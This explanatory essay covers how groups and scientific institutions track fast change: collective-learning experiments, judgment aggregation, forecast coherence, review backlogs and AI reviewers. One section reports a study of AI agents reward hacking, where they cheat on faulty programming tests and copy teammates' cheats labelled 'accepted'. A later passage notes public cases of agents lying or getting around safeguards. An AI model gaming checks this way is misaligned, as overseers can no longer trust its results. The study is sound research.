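|---|---|---|
| Positions only | +1,287 (−791 to 3,366) | −835 (−1,654 to −36) |
| Positions and voluntarily shared success | +3,138 (1,126 to 5,079) | −299 (−1,170 to 538) |
| Positions and everyone's success | +5,236 (3,374 to 7,130) | +1,710 (573 to 2,804) |

When the target moved fast, people who saw only each other's positions did worse than people playing alone. The evidence for this is weak because the interval barely excludes zero, and the more usual 95% interval would probably include it. There is much stronger evidence, at both speeds, that groups benefit from seeing everyone's success.

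Chirkov and colleagues had expected groups to do better than solitary players even without the beams. In an earlier experiment, people who watched the others from above could tell from their movements who was succeeding. From ground level, players could do this to a limited degree when the target was slow, but not when it was fast.

In games with beams, players turned towards anyone who found the fast target, most of all about ten seconds later. Without beams, players missed most of the others' discoveries. Players who could see everyone's success also followed others more when the others were doing better than them.

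Players who moved towards the others' positions tended to track the target less well, while those who matched the others' direction of movement tended to track it better. The others' positions lagged behind the target, but their direction reflected a guess about where it was going, which made up for part of the delay.

Players who saw everyone's success responded least to their own detectors. This worked because the beams were always accurate, and the experiment does not show what would happen if some were misleading. The average score rose and scores varied less between players, but no group did better than the best individuals could.

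### Speed, selectivity and group size

Chirkov and colleagues also simulated the task with artificial players who varied in how selectively they followed others. The most selective followed only players who were doing better than they were. The researchers compared four target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the players' own speed. Groups of highly selective players beat a lone player on both measures, staying on the target and staying near its centre, only at the 40% speed.

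At 20%, the lone player could follow the target without much help. At 80% and above, other players' positions went out of date so quickly that groups gained only a little time on the target, however selective they were. So in this task, selective copying helped groups most when the speed of change was moderate.

Chirkov and colleagues simulated groups of 3 to 99 players. Selective copying helped most when the players were poor at tracking the target themselves. Players who copied unselectively were more likely to follow each other away from the target in larger groups. In these simulations, selective copying was enough to produce the pattern seen in the experiment, but the researchers chose the rules that the artificial players followed.

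Some experiments change who is well informed. In *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues, 2020), people estimated the strength of a correlation from a plot of points, and some got clearer plots than others. After ten rounds, the experimenters reshuffled who got the clearer plots without telling anyone.

Groups coped well when their members learned how accurate people's answers had been and could choose whom to follow. Their joint estimates were more accurate than those of their best member. Almaatouq and colleagues explain that accurate members gained influence as the connections in the network changed, and were also harder to sway. A new technology may require a similar shift in influence when long experience with the old one is no longer a sign of expertise.

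### When success is luck

Copying successful people works less well if success depends heavily on chance. In *Meta-control of social learning strategies*, Yaman, Bredeche and colleagues (2022) simulated populations in which some individuals copied either the most successful individual or the majority. After the better option changed, populations that copied success recovered faster. But when payoffs were very noisy, populations that copied the majority did better later, because the most successful individual had often chosen the worse option and been lucky.

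A single success could easily mislead people in the experiment by Abofol and colleagues. After the switch, the worse button still won half the time, and the better one won 70% of the time. Suppose that eight out of ten people are still using the worse button. In the next round, an average of four of them win, as do 1.4 of the two people using the better button. Someone who copies a random winner therefore picks the worse button 74% of the time, only slightly less than the 80% for someone who copies a random member of the group.

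Results over many rounds would help separate luck from good choices. But soon after a change, most of a long record predates it. A company's reputation, for example, may rest on products it made under quite different conditions.

### From minutes to institutions

In nearly all of these games, people learned within seconds how well they had done and had many chances to improve. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* (Shirado 2022) shows how much these conditions can matter. Groups of about 15 people played four rounds in which a "disaster" might strike. Each player started a round with a dollar and could pay 50 cents to evacuate. One player knew in advance whether the disaster was coming. In some groups, players could send each other signals of safety or danger.

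In the first round, about 80% of players failed to evacuate before a real disaster, whether or not they could communicate. False reassurances drowned out the true warnings. When there was no danger, communication helped by preventing needless evacuations.

By the fourth round, evacuation before real disasters had risen by 22 percentage points among isolated players, by 33 in fixed networks, and by 47 in groups whose members could change whom they listened to after seeing how others had done in the last round. The first round is the relevant one for a catastrophe that allows no second attempt. But the players had no emergency services and, unlike real institutions, had never used drills to practise for rare disasters.

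It is also hard to tell who is succeeding at preventing something that has never happened, because a company without a serious accident may be careful or just lucky. Visible success is therefore more useful for questions with frequent results, such as whether a tool saves time, than for questions about rare catastrophes.

Institutions have resources that these groups lacked. In most of the experiments, participants could not talk to each other. The review *Beyond collective intelligence* lists written records, norms and laws among the things that affect how real collectives adapt. An institution can date its findings or pay someone to look for changes. It can also bring in outsiders who do not share its members' memories, as Lejarraga and colleagues recommend.

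These resources can also slow an institution down, since a law or a budget is harder to change than a choice of button. In *Decision Centralization and Learning from Experience in Groups*, Park, Gonzalez and Puranam point out that there is limited evidence for researchers' common assumption that organisations learn from experience much as individuals do. They also note that groups in organisations often make decisions centrally. Abofol's groups, by contrast, decided by majority vote.

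The comparison between groups and individuals is probably the least useful part of these results for institutions, because they are not deciding whether to replace a group with one average person. They can choose whether to punish dissent and whether to publish how well their methods are working, and the experiments that compare different kinds of groups bear more directly on those choices. These experiments suggest whether such a rule might help or hurt, but fifteen-minute sessions with strangers cannot show how large the effect would be over ten years.

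Longer experiments might give different results even with the same rules. As the session went on, players in Chirkov's groups became more selective about whom they followed while searching. None of the experiments steadily sped up the rate of change during a game.

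## How a breakdown could be tested

The claim that collective reasoning is breaking down is hard to refute because almost any observation seems to fit it. A critic can call experts confused when they disagree about a new AI system and conformist when they agree. *Open Problems in AI-Mediated Epistemic Resilience* (Hallgren, 2026) raises this difficulty and leaves it open. A shared view may mean that many people found the truth independently, or that they all relied on the same few sources. Hallgren also distinguishes failures that everyone notices, such as the financial crisis of 2008, from errors that nobody inside the system can recognise any more. Without an outside standard of truth, no evidence could refute a claim about such hidden errors.

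A refutable claim names a group, a question with a known answer, a comparison and a period. For example, one could claim that when the facts change faster, groups of this kind do worse than the pooled judgments of the same number of people who never talk to each other.

### What to measure

Measuring tracking error requires knowing the truth. In an experiment, the designer sets what is true. Outside experiments, researchers have to choose questions that events will soon settle.

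Recovery time is how long a group takes after a change to bring its error back below a fixed limit and keep it there. Some groups will not have recovered when the observation ends, and leaving them out would make recovery look faster than it is. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) had this problem in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* when they timed pricing errors in one-hour samples. If an error was present in both the first and the last five minutes, they listed it separately as lasting at least 50 minutes. An experiment could treat unrecovered groups the same way.

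Researchers can measure coherence without knowing the truth, so it suits questions that may stay open for decades, such as the chance of a catastrophe. But the results are easy to misread, because a group can contradict itself even when none of its members do.

### Consistent members, inconsistent group

Suppose a three-member board has to decide whether a company should withhold a new AI system that might be able to do something dangerous, X. The members vote on three statements.

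| | The system can do X | If it can, it should be withheld | It should be withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other because the first two statements imply the third. List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating sets of judgments*. In one of their examples, three employees all oppose giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device, although different majorities of them think that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that they can bear the loss.

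List and Pettit proved that changing the voting threshold does not remove the problem. No method can always produce a complete and consistent set of verdicts if it accepts every combination of consistent individual views, gives all members equal weight, and decides every statement by the same rule, looking only at the votes on that statement. A board that votes on a single yes-or-no question avoids the problem. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) explains that majority voting can produce inconsistent verdicts once the agenda contains three or more statements that cannot all be true together, but could be if any one of them were left out.

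Groups avoid the dilemma by giving up one of the conditions. The board could vote only on the first two statements and accept what follows from them, which would mean withholding the system. It could vote only on the last statement, which would mean releasing the system. It could let the chair decide. Or the members could talk until their views line up on a single scale, since the majority then agrees with the member in the middle on every statement.

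Some incoherence therefore comes from the voting method, even if everyone reasons well. There are four consistent ways to answer the board's three statements. If members were equally likely to hold any of the four, the majority's answers would contradict each other about 9% of the time in boards of three and almost 25% of the time in very large ones. Contradictory decisions by an agency suggest a breakdown only if they become more common than this kind of baseline.

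Conformity can make a group more coherent. If everyone copies one consistent member, the majority is also consistent, however wrong that member is. A researcher who measured only coherence might mistake such a group for a healthy one, so any test also needs to measure tracking error.

The dilemma can also build up over time. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, and has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. When a technology is changing quickly, however, votes that seem inconsistent may only reflect that change. A board that votes in January that the technology cannot do X, and in June that it can, may have been right both times. Researchers should therefore ask all the linked questions on the same day.

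### Probabilities that do not add up

People can also state how likely they think something is. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who assigns both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election. A bettor could sell this forecaster a ticket on each party for 60 cents, with each ticket paying $1 if that party wins. The bettor would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

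Paleka and colleagues use the profit that a bettor could guarantee as a measure of incoherence. If a forecaster gives an event the probability a and its opposite the probability b, the measure is

−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The measure is zero if a and b add up to 100%. For 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the limit for passing because even a good forecaster's answers vary a little from one attempt to the next. For 89% and 1% the sum is also off by ten points, but the measure is more than five times as high because it is stricter for probabilities near 0% or 100%.

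Averaging probabilities avoids the discursive dilemma. If the three board members express their answers as 100% or 0%, the averages for the three statements are 67%, 67% and 33%, which are coherent. If every member has coherent probabilities for the same set of events, their averages are coherent too. This board contradicts itself only when it turns its averages into yes-or-no answers. Contradictions can also appear when different people judge different events, as they usually do in large organisations.

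Individuals are often incoherent too. Osherson, Lane and colleagues, in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, asked college students about the chances of various weather events, and none gave coherent answers. A group's incoherence therefore means little without a comparison to its members' incoherence.

Coherence is some evidence of accuracy, but how strong depends on the forecaster. When Osherson and colleagues replaced each student's estimates with the nearest coherent set, the estimates became reliably more accurate. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, also cite recent evidence that more coherent forecasts tend to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues ran ten consistency checks on AI models from 2024. Some checks predicted accuracy very well (with correlations above 0.9) and others hardly at all. But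 adjusting an AI's forecasts to pass certain checks did not help it pass the others or make it more accurate. An institution that adjusted its published probabilities to be coherent might likewise look better informed without forecasting more accurately.

Prediction markets show group incoherence on a large scale. On Polymarket, traders buy shares that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a share's price works roughly like a probability. The prices for all possible outcomes of an event should add up to a dollar. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) found that they sometimes did not, and estimated that traders made about $40 million from such inconsistencies in a year. Gebele and colleagues estimated a profit of only $1.12 million for a partly overlapping period, but they counted just two strategies that they could reconstruct from transaction records.

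Their study also suggests why some inconsistencies last. If the "yes" shares for every outcome together cost 95 cents, a trader can buy the whole set and is guaranteed a dollar, but only once the event is decided. If the "no" shares are too cheap, Polymarket lets traders convert them into cash and other shares immediately. Pricing errors were much rarer among the "no" shares, and probably shorter, although the evidence on duration is limited. Traders made $1.086 million through conversion and only $32,000 by waiting. In most institutions, nobody earns anything by pointing out that two official statements conflict, so contradictions there might last much longer.

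### Groups that adapted to something else

An experiment that measures only a group's answers can miss why the group fails. In *Beyond collective intelligence*, Mirta Galesic and 19 co-authors propose studying "collective adaptation", which they describe as the interplay between the rules people use to combine what others think, their social environment, and the kinds of problems they face. The rules include following the majority, averaging, and copying someone with high status, and the social environment includes networks and institutions. Each of the three changes in response to the other two.

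Well-connected networks and fast copying work well for simple problems with one clearly best solution, but sparser networks and more individual exploration often do better when many decent solutions can distract people from a better one. A group that has become tightly connected while solving simple problems may therefore struggle when the problems become complex. Galesic and colleagues note that such a group can do worse than if it had never adapted.

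A group's history matters for the same reason. Two countries may respond differently to the same pandemic because one has a strong central government and the other has strong regional governments. Groups may also stick with familiar methods because every alternative makes things worse at first. And a group that looks foolish on the one problem a researcher measures may be coping reasonably with several others.

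As it stands, the framework is too flexible to refute, because some past adaptation could explain almost any failure. Galesic and colleagues themselves ask for mathematical or computational models that make quantitative predictions. The framework is still useful for designing a test. It suggests putting groups through a slow period first, so that they can adapt to it, and recording whom people listen to and how they combine opinions before and after the pace changes.

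### An illustrative experiment

The following design is an illustration. Nobody has run it, and all the numbers are examples.

Groups of 12 people watch four buttons, one of which pays best under a hidden rule. In every round, each person sees a somewhat unreliable payoff from each button and names the button they think pays best. They also see what the other members named in the previous round. The group's answer is the button that most members name. The rule changes every 60 rounds at first, then every 20, then every 5, and finally every 60 again. With 120 rounds at each speed and eight seconds per round, a session takes just over an hour.

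Other people do the same task alone. The researchers randomly sort them into sets of 12 and count their answers as votes. Each set has as much independent evidence as a real group, so any difference between their results comes from the group's interaction. The researchers also compare the groups with the average person working alone, which is an easier standard to meet.

About every 20 rounds, at random moments, each member also gives a probability for just one button, with three members assigned to each button. The four average probabilities should add up to 100%. They probably won't add up exactly even for people who never interact, so the sets of 12 solitary people answer the same questions for comparison.

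Suppose the pooled answers are wrong for three rounds after every change and right the rest of the time. The table shows how often three groups would then be wrong.

| Rule changes every | Pooled answers | Group that only lags | Group one round slower | Group that stays confused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 rounds | 5% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| 20 rounds | 15% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| 5 rounds | 60% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
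| 60 rounds again | 5% | 5% | 7% | 30% |

An error rate of 60% can be the result of lag alone. In that case the error rises with the speed of change and falls again afterwards, and talking to each other has done the members no harm. If members lose one more round by waiting for others to change their minds, the delay makes little difference in the slow periods. In the fast period it adds 20 percentage points, bringing the error rate to 80%, slightly worse than the 75% expected from random guessing. This group breaks down at high speed. The group in the last column breaks down differently, because its errors outlast the fast period. A persistent contradiction in the group's probabilities would count as the same kind of failure, even if its error rate returned to normal.

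People also get tired, which might make a group do badly in the last period regardless of the speed of change. The experiment therefore needs further groups for whom the rule changes every 60 rounds throughout. Researchers can then compare the last-period results of groups that have been through rapid change with those of groups that have not.

To make the prediction refutable, the researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference matters, say five percentage points. They should treat each group, rather than each person, as one observation, since members influence each other. If error rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of ten points, the researchers need about 63 groups and 63 pooled sets to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap. That is about 1,500 people, more than twice as many as in the slot machine experiment or the astronaut game, and the groups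 with a steady pace would add to that total.

A small experiment can easily miss a gap, so failing to find one would not refute the prediction. With 63 groups on each side, the 95% interval for the gap would extend about 3.5 points in each direction. An interval entirely below five points at every speed would refute, for this task, the claim that rapid change makes groups substantially worse than pooled individuals. The claim about lasting confusion would fail if, in the final period, the groups that had been through rapid change stayed within the agreed margins of the steady groups on both errors and contradictions.

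Some results would support neither claim. If groups did worse than the pooled answers by the same amount at every speed, they would be bad at the task, but speed would not be the cause. If nobody could follow a rule that changes every five rounds, the result would reflect a limit of individuals. The researchers could check this by calculating how well an ideal observer would do with the same information.

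A refutation would also apply only to strangers playing for an hour. The design would be more useful for institutions if it compared several kinds of groups, for example by showing half the groups how old each member's opinion is. Then, even if some groups broke down, the comparison might show which rule would have prevented it.

### Natural experiments

Journals and agencies adopt rules about AI at different times, so researchers can compare those that have already adopted them with those that have not. Researchers need such comparisons because they cannot randomly assign some governments to faster technological change.

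Suppose some journals start to require the exact version of any AI model that authors test, and similar journals introduce the same rule two years later. During the first year, the tested models become two months newer at the early journals and one month older at the others. The estimated effect of the rule is then to make tested models three months newer. This estimate assumes that the age of tested models would have changed by the same amount at both sets of journals without the rule, which is doubtful if the early ones acted because they had a worse problem. Authors might also send outdated work to the journals without the rule.

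Polymarket used a different trading system before late 2022. Gebele and colleagues treat comparisons between the old and new systems as only descriptive, because trading volume and much else changed too. Comparing two sides of the same market at the same time is more convincing, though it is still not a randomised experiment.

A comparison can also become impossible when everyone adopts the new technology, as METR found when programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so the best time to plan such a study is before a rule or tool spreads. Natural experiments also rarely involve questions whose correct answers are known, so researchers will often have to measure something related, such as how long contradictory advice from two agencies stays in force.

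### Simulated people and AI agents

In a simulation, researchers can run thousands of societies at every speed of technological change and know the truth exactly, but they also decide how the simulated people behave. Galesic and colleagues describe several kinds of models, each with its own gaps. Evolutionary models usually leave out realistic networks, while models borrowed from physics treat people somewhat like particles and would need additional rules for how groups change their methods. Simulations can help researchers work out what lag and breakdown would look like before anyone recruits participants. Researchers need data on real groups over time to find out which of the two happens.

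Populations of AI agents fall between simulations and experiments with people, because researchers do not write the agents' behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six advanced models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. Their instructions were not to work around the tests and to report any task they could not complete.

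Only 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents who could see a teammate's cheat that the system had labelled "accepted". An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the teammate's cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was labelled "accepted". Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

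Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the next problem. In another experiment, agents solved two problems in a single conversation. Of those shown an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those who were not. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A test for lasting confusion should look for this kind of result, in which the effect mostly disappears when a new agent takes over.

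The methods are a good model for research on people. Before each experiment, Vaid fixed the sample size, the analysis and a range for the expected result. In many of the experiments, Vaid changed only one detail, such as the label on a cheat. When some agents in the large networks cheated before any neighbour had, Vaid ran another experiment to test whether the size of the team or the sight of honest teammates failing could explain it. Few researchers studying human groups would have the resources to follow up every surprise like this.

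Vaid counted each agent once per round, so the number of separate agents is smaller, closer to 12,000. The 12 large networks account for almost half of the total, but 12 networks were too few to say with confidence whether cheating spreads further when links are random (34%) than when neighbours also know each other (26%).

About 80% of the agents also ran on the same model, which makes them more like copies of one person than a varied population. Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

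No people took part. Vaid expected agents to respond to a group's approval much as humans do, because the agents learned from human writing. The results fit that idea, but they also fit a simpler explanation that Vaid mentions, which is that the cheat just shows agents a method that works. The agents had also been told the rule they broke, so their cheating is not evidence that they held false beliefs.

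Agents could still make the four-button experiment cheaper. Researchers could run it with thousands of groups of agents to find the speeds at which interaction starts to do harm, then recruit people to test only those speeds. If people behaved differently from the agents, the researchers would at least have learned that agents are a poor substitute for people.

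## How fast science can check and settle claims

A finding changes what most people believe only after someone has checked it and enough experts have accepted it. AI now lets researchers and programmers produce papers, proofs and code much faster, so reviewers have more to check. AI systems also change within months, which leaves experts less time to agree on the facts about them before those facts change.

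### Why delays can grow suddenly

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why a checking system can cope for years and then quickly fall behind. Suppose reviewers can handle m papers a week on average, and papers arrive at an average rate of a per week. In the simplest model, papers arrive at random moments, reviewers take them one at a time, and the length of a review varies randomly. As long as a is smaller than m, the average time from submission to finished review is

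1 / (m − a) weeks.

The table shows the result for reviewers who work around the clock and can handle 100 papers a week.

| Papers arriving per week | Average time to a finished review |
|---|---|
| 50 | 3.4 hours |
| 80 | 8.4 hours |
| 90 | 17 hours |
| 95 | 1.4 days |
| 99 | 7 days |

Going from 95 to 99 papers adds only about 4% to the load, but it makes the average time five times as long. Reviewers sometimes run out of papers in a quiet week, and they cannot save the unused hours for a busy one. Near full capacity, they have almost no spare time to clear a backlog.

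When papers arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, the backlog keeps growing. If reviewers can handle 100 papers a week and 110 arrive, 520 papers are waiting after a year, and a new one waits more than five weeks. Even if arrivals then fall to 95 a week, clearing the backlog takes another two years. Delays that last long after a surge can therefore look like a breakdown in reviewing, even though the reviewers are working as well as before.

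Reviewing capacity can also shrink while reviewers work as hard as before. Reviewers used to treat clear, thorough writing as a sign of careful work. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that AI has ended this shortcut, since anyone can now produce a long and polished paper. Suppose a committee has 100 hours a week, a full review takes four hours, and a quick rejection takes 15 minutes. If a quick look is enough for half the papers, the committee can handle 47 a week. If every paper needs a full review, it can handle only 25. Kostakos wants reviewers to mostly ignore the writing. That would stop polish from misleading them, but it would not recover the lost time.

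People rarely let a backlog of unchecked papers grow for years. They turn papers away, check each one less carefully, or automate some of the checking.

### Limits on submissions

arXiv is the world's largest server for preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, it received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Volunteer moderators screen these papers without reviewing them in depth. Even so, the September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

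On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris called this a stopgap that would give arXiv time to improve its moderation and work out what to expect of authors who use AI. Submissions rose another 4% that month, to a record 42,152 (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). One month is weak evidence about the cap, because even more papers might have arrived without it. But the cap applies to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large team can easily get round it by taking turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out.

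The biologist Avasthi (2026) objected that the amount of science entering the record now depends on moderators' available hours, when it should depend on how much science people do. In the queue model, moderators' hours set the pace once submissions exceed capacity, with or without a cap, which suggests a partial reply. A cap only makes papers wait with their authors instead of with the moderators. It is still crude, because it holds back a careful and productive researcher as much as a careless one.

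SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to ease the pressure on its moderators, according to its director, Cohen (2026). This kind of limit slows the sharing of findings about AI, which go out of date unusually fast.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. For 2027, its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. It limited each author to five submissions, but STOC's public list still has 1,665. If each paper needed three readers from the 99-member committee, each member would have to read about 50 papers. Submissions to other conferences have grown faster. By the committee's figures, submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for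 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

The committee also worries that AI makes it possible to solve an important open problem without understanding it or why it matters. Authors therefore have to send a 20- to 30-minute video of at least one of them explaining the work, though they may use AI to prepare the talk. The video replaces some of the effort that good writing used to require. The requirement could also keep out good work, because STOC lets reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

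Some researchers are reconsidering what conferences are for. In *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio ask which traditional goals of FOCS, another major theory conference, should remain priorities in 2027. The options include selecting the best papers, spreading results and bringing people together.

### When programmers checked a smaller share of the code

Software companies keep detailed records of who checked what, so researchers can see how these companies cope with overload. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. They reached that target, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes) completed per developer, in the tenth month.

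During the study, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. People did somewhat more reviewing, but the company closed most of the gap with AI reviewers, so people checked a smaller share of the changes.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
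| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it suggests that some of the earlier human review prevented few obvious errors.

He and his colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. The company was unusually well suited to AI, with unlimited budgets for the tools and many new projects. Its experience may also not carry over to science, because users often notice faulty software within days, whereas a faulty medical finding can mislead doctors for years.

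Large gains in writing code do not necessarily bring equally large gains in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Using all the available kinds of AI tools led developers to save 180% more changes to their code, but to work on only 50% more projects and make only 30% more software releases. Chen and Stratton estimate that AI agents led developers to write 30% more code, but rule out an increase of more than 12% in the output of the developers' firms.

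Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which AI's work and the human effort that follows it can barely replace each other (the "elasticity of substitution" is 0.25). If both have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for illustration, the model becomes

output = ((A⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3),

where A is the amount of work AI delivers, H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of A raises it by only 26%, because H stays the same. Further progress in writing code then matters much less than any change that lets people, or machines in their place, check and release more of it.

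Small projects have fewer ways to add reviewers. *The Final Bottleneck* describes Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers do not already trust. This protects the maintainers' time but makes it harder for an unknown programmer to contribute something useful.

### AI reviewers

AI can also increase reviewing capacity. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a pilot of AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference. Of the authors and committee members who answered a survey, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. But 49.4% thought the AI reviews missed points that a human would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said the reviews had changed their view of a paper.

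Several AI reviewers are less useful than the same number of human reviewers because the AIs tend to notice the same things. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Points raised only by AI reviewers were correct 81.8% of the time, so a single AI reviewer can add a lot to a human panel. However, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two humans.

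Authors can also use AI before they submit, which removes errors without adding to reviewers' work. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) cites trials of a Google tool at STOC and ICML, a machine learning conference, in which 35.4% of theory-paper authors found gaps that took them more than an hour to fix. Such tools also make it easier to write more papers, so the net effect on reviewers is unclear.

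### Proofs that nobody reads

Machines can fully check some claims. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. People can therefore use a proof that passes even if an AI they do not trust wrote it. Until recently, writing such proofs about software took experts years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that covered 123 open-source software libraries. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned the tests into mathematical statements, such as that no input below a certain size can crash the program. The AI model Claude then wrote proofs of these statements, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает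 технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the earlier testing had missed.

The 180 million lines of proofs in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) would take about 25 years to read at one line per second, 40 hours a week. A reviewer can skip the proofs but still has to read the statements they prove. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantees cover 239 specified entry points, inputs under 64 MB, and a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. A program that meets this standard can still give wrong answers, because the proofs only rule out crashes.

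A common objection is that a proof can be certain without anyone understanding why the result is true. The mathematician William Thurston argued in a 1994 essay that the real product of mathematicians' work is human understanding, and that theorems are a means to it. People who understand a proof can often see where else its ideas apply and which assumptions matter. The STOC committee's rule about videos rests on a similar view.

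How much this objection matters depends on what people want from the proof. Someone who wants a library that does not crash loses little by not reading 600,000 lines about it. Mathematicians lose more, but certainty still helps them, since they can study why a result is true without worrying that it may be false. (Whether they will keep the skills to do so is less certain.)

The more serious limit is that a proof checker cannot settle claims about the world. No logical proof can establish how a drug affects patients or whether AI will lower wages. Researchers can prove results about a precise model of such a question, but they need observations to find out whether the model is right. Most disputes about the risks of new technology also require observations to settle.

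### More papers, slower turnover

After a paper passes review, researchers still have to find and read it. In a possible parallel, Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps were released after mid-2025 in the app stores they examined, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not increase. The additional apps may have been poor, or users may have needed more time to find them.

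In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In fields that published more papers each year, the most-cited papers received a larger share of the citations, and the list of those papers changed less from year to year. In electrical engineering, for example, the top 1% of papers received about 9% of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year and about 17% when it published 100,000.

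Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers have too little time to consider unfamiliar ideas, so they relate each new paper to well-known ones. Many new ideas also compete for attention at once, and few gain enough early readers to spread. So a field can grow quickly while its central ideas hardly change.

Citations are an imperfect measure of ideas, and researchers cannot randomly make some fields larger than others. Part of the pattern might be healthy, because a field that has found good foundations has less reason to replace them. Still, the finding weakens the assumption that doubling the number of papers doubles progress.

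Narayanan and Kapoor warn in *Could AI slow science?* that AI could make the problem worse, because scientists already have incentives to produce too many papers and AI makes papers easier to produce. A reader replied that their argument is about the language models of mid-2025, while the predictions they criticise are about future AI that may be very different. This reply is stronger now, because newer systems have solved open problems as well as written more papers. But people still have to read about better discoveries, and AI will ease the shortage of readers only if it helps people find and understand the papers that matter.

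### Slow on purpose

In the Planned Obsolescence essay, Ajeya Cotra defends science's slow norms but fears their consequences. Scientists have biases and conflicts of interest, and outsiders cannot easily check whether a scientist is honest. They can more easily check whether a study followed rules such as announcing its methods in advance, allowing others to repeat it and passing peer review. These rules delay agreement because they exclude arguments that are sound but speculative. Cotra expects that if governments relaxed their standards of evidence, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write good rules for AI.

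Cotra's main example is climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) issued its first assessment report in 1990, 94 years after Svante Arrhenius published his estimate of global warming. She fears that AI will not leave that much time.

Scientific caution explains only part of those 94 years. Continuous measurements of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere did not begin until 1958, and detailed climate models required computers. Arrhenius also overestimated the warming. He calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide would warm the planet by five to six degrees Celsius, while the best current estimate is about three. If everyone had believed him at once, they would have recognized a real danger but thought it was larger than it was.

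Fast progress also gives Cotra some reason for hope, because it produces evidence faster. People used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet, or let them run without supervision. Companies have since done all three. Researchers have collected thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating or getting around safeguards. She does not expect evidence as strong as that linking tobacco to lung cancer, but she thinks scientists could agree on enough to justify serious technical standards in time.

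Whether faster AI progress helps people agree depends on how long evidence stays relevant. Suppose researchers publish 200 useful studies a year and each stays relevant for two years, so that about 400 are relevant at any time. If AI progress doubled in speed, researchers might publish 400 studies a year, but each would stay relevant for only one year. There would still be about 400 relevant studies, and reviewers would have twice as many new ones to check each year. Faster progress therefore helps only if evidence accumulates faster than it goes out of date, or if some findings hold for many generations of AI.

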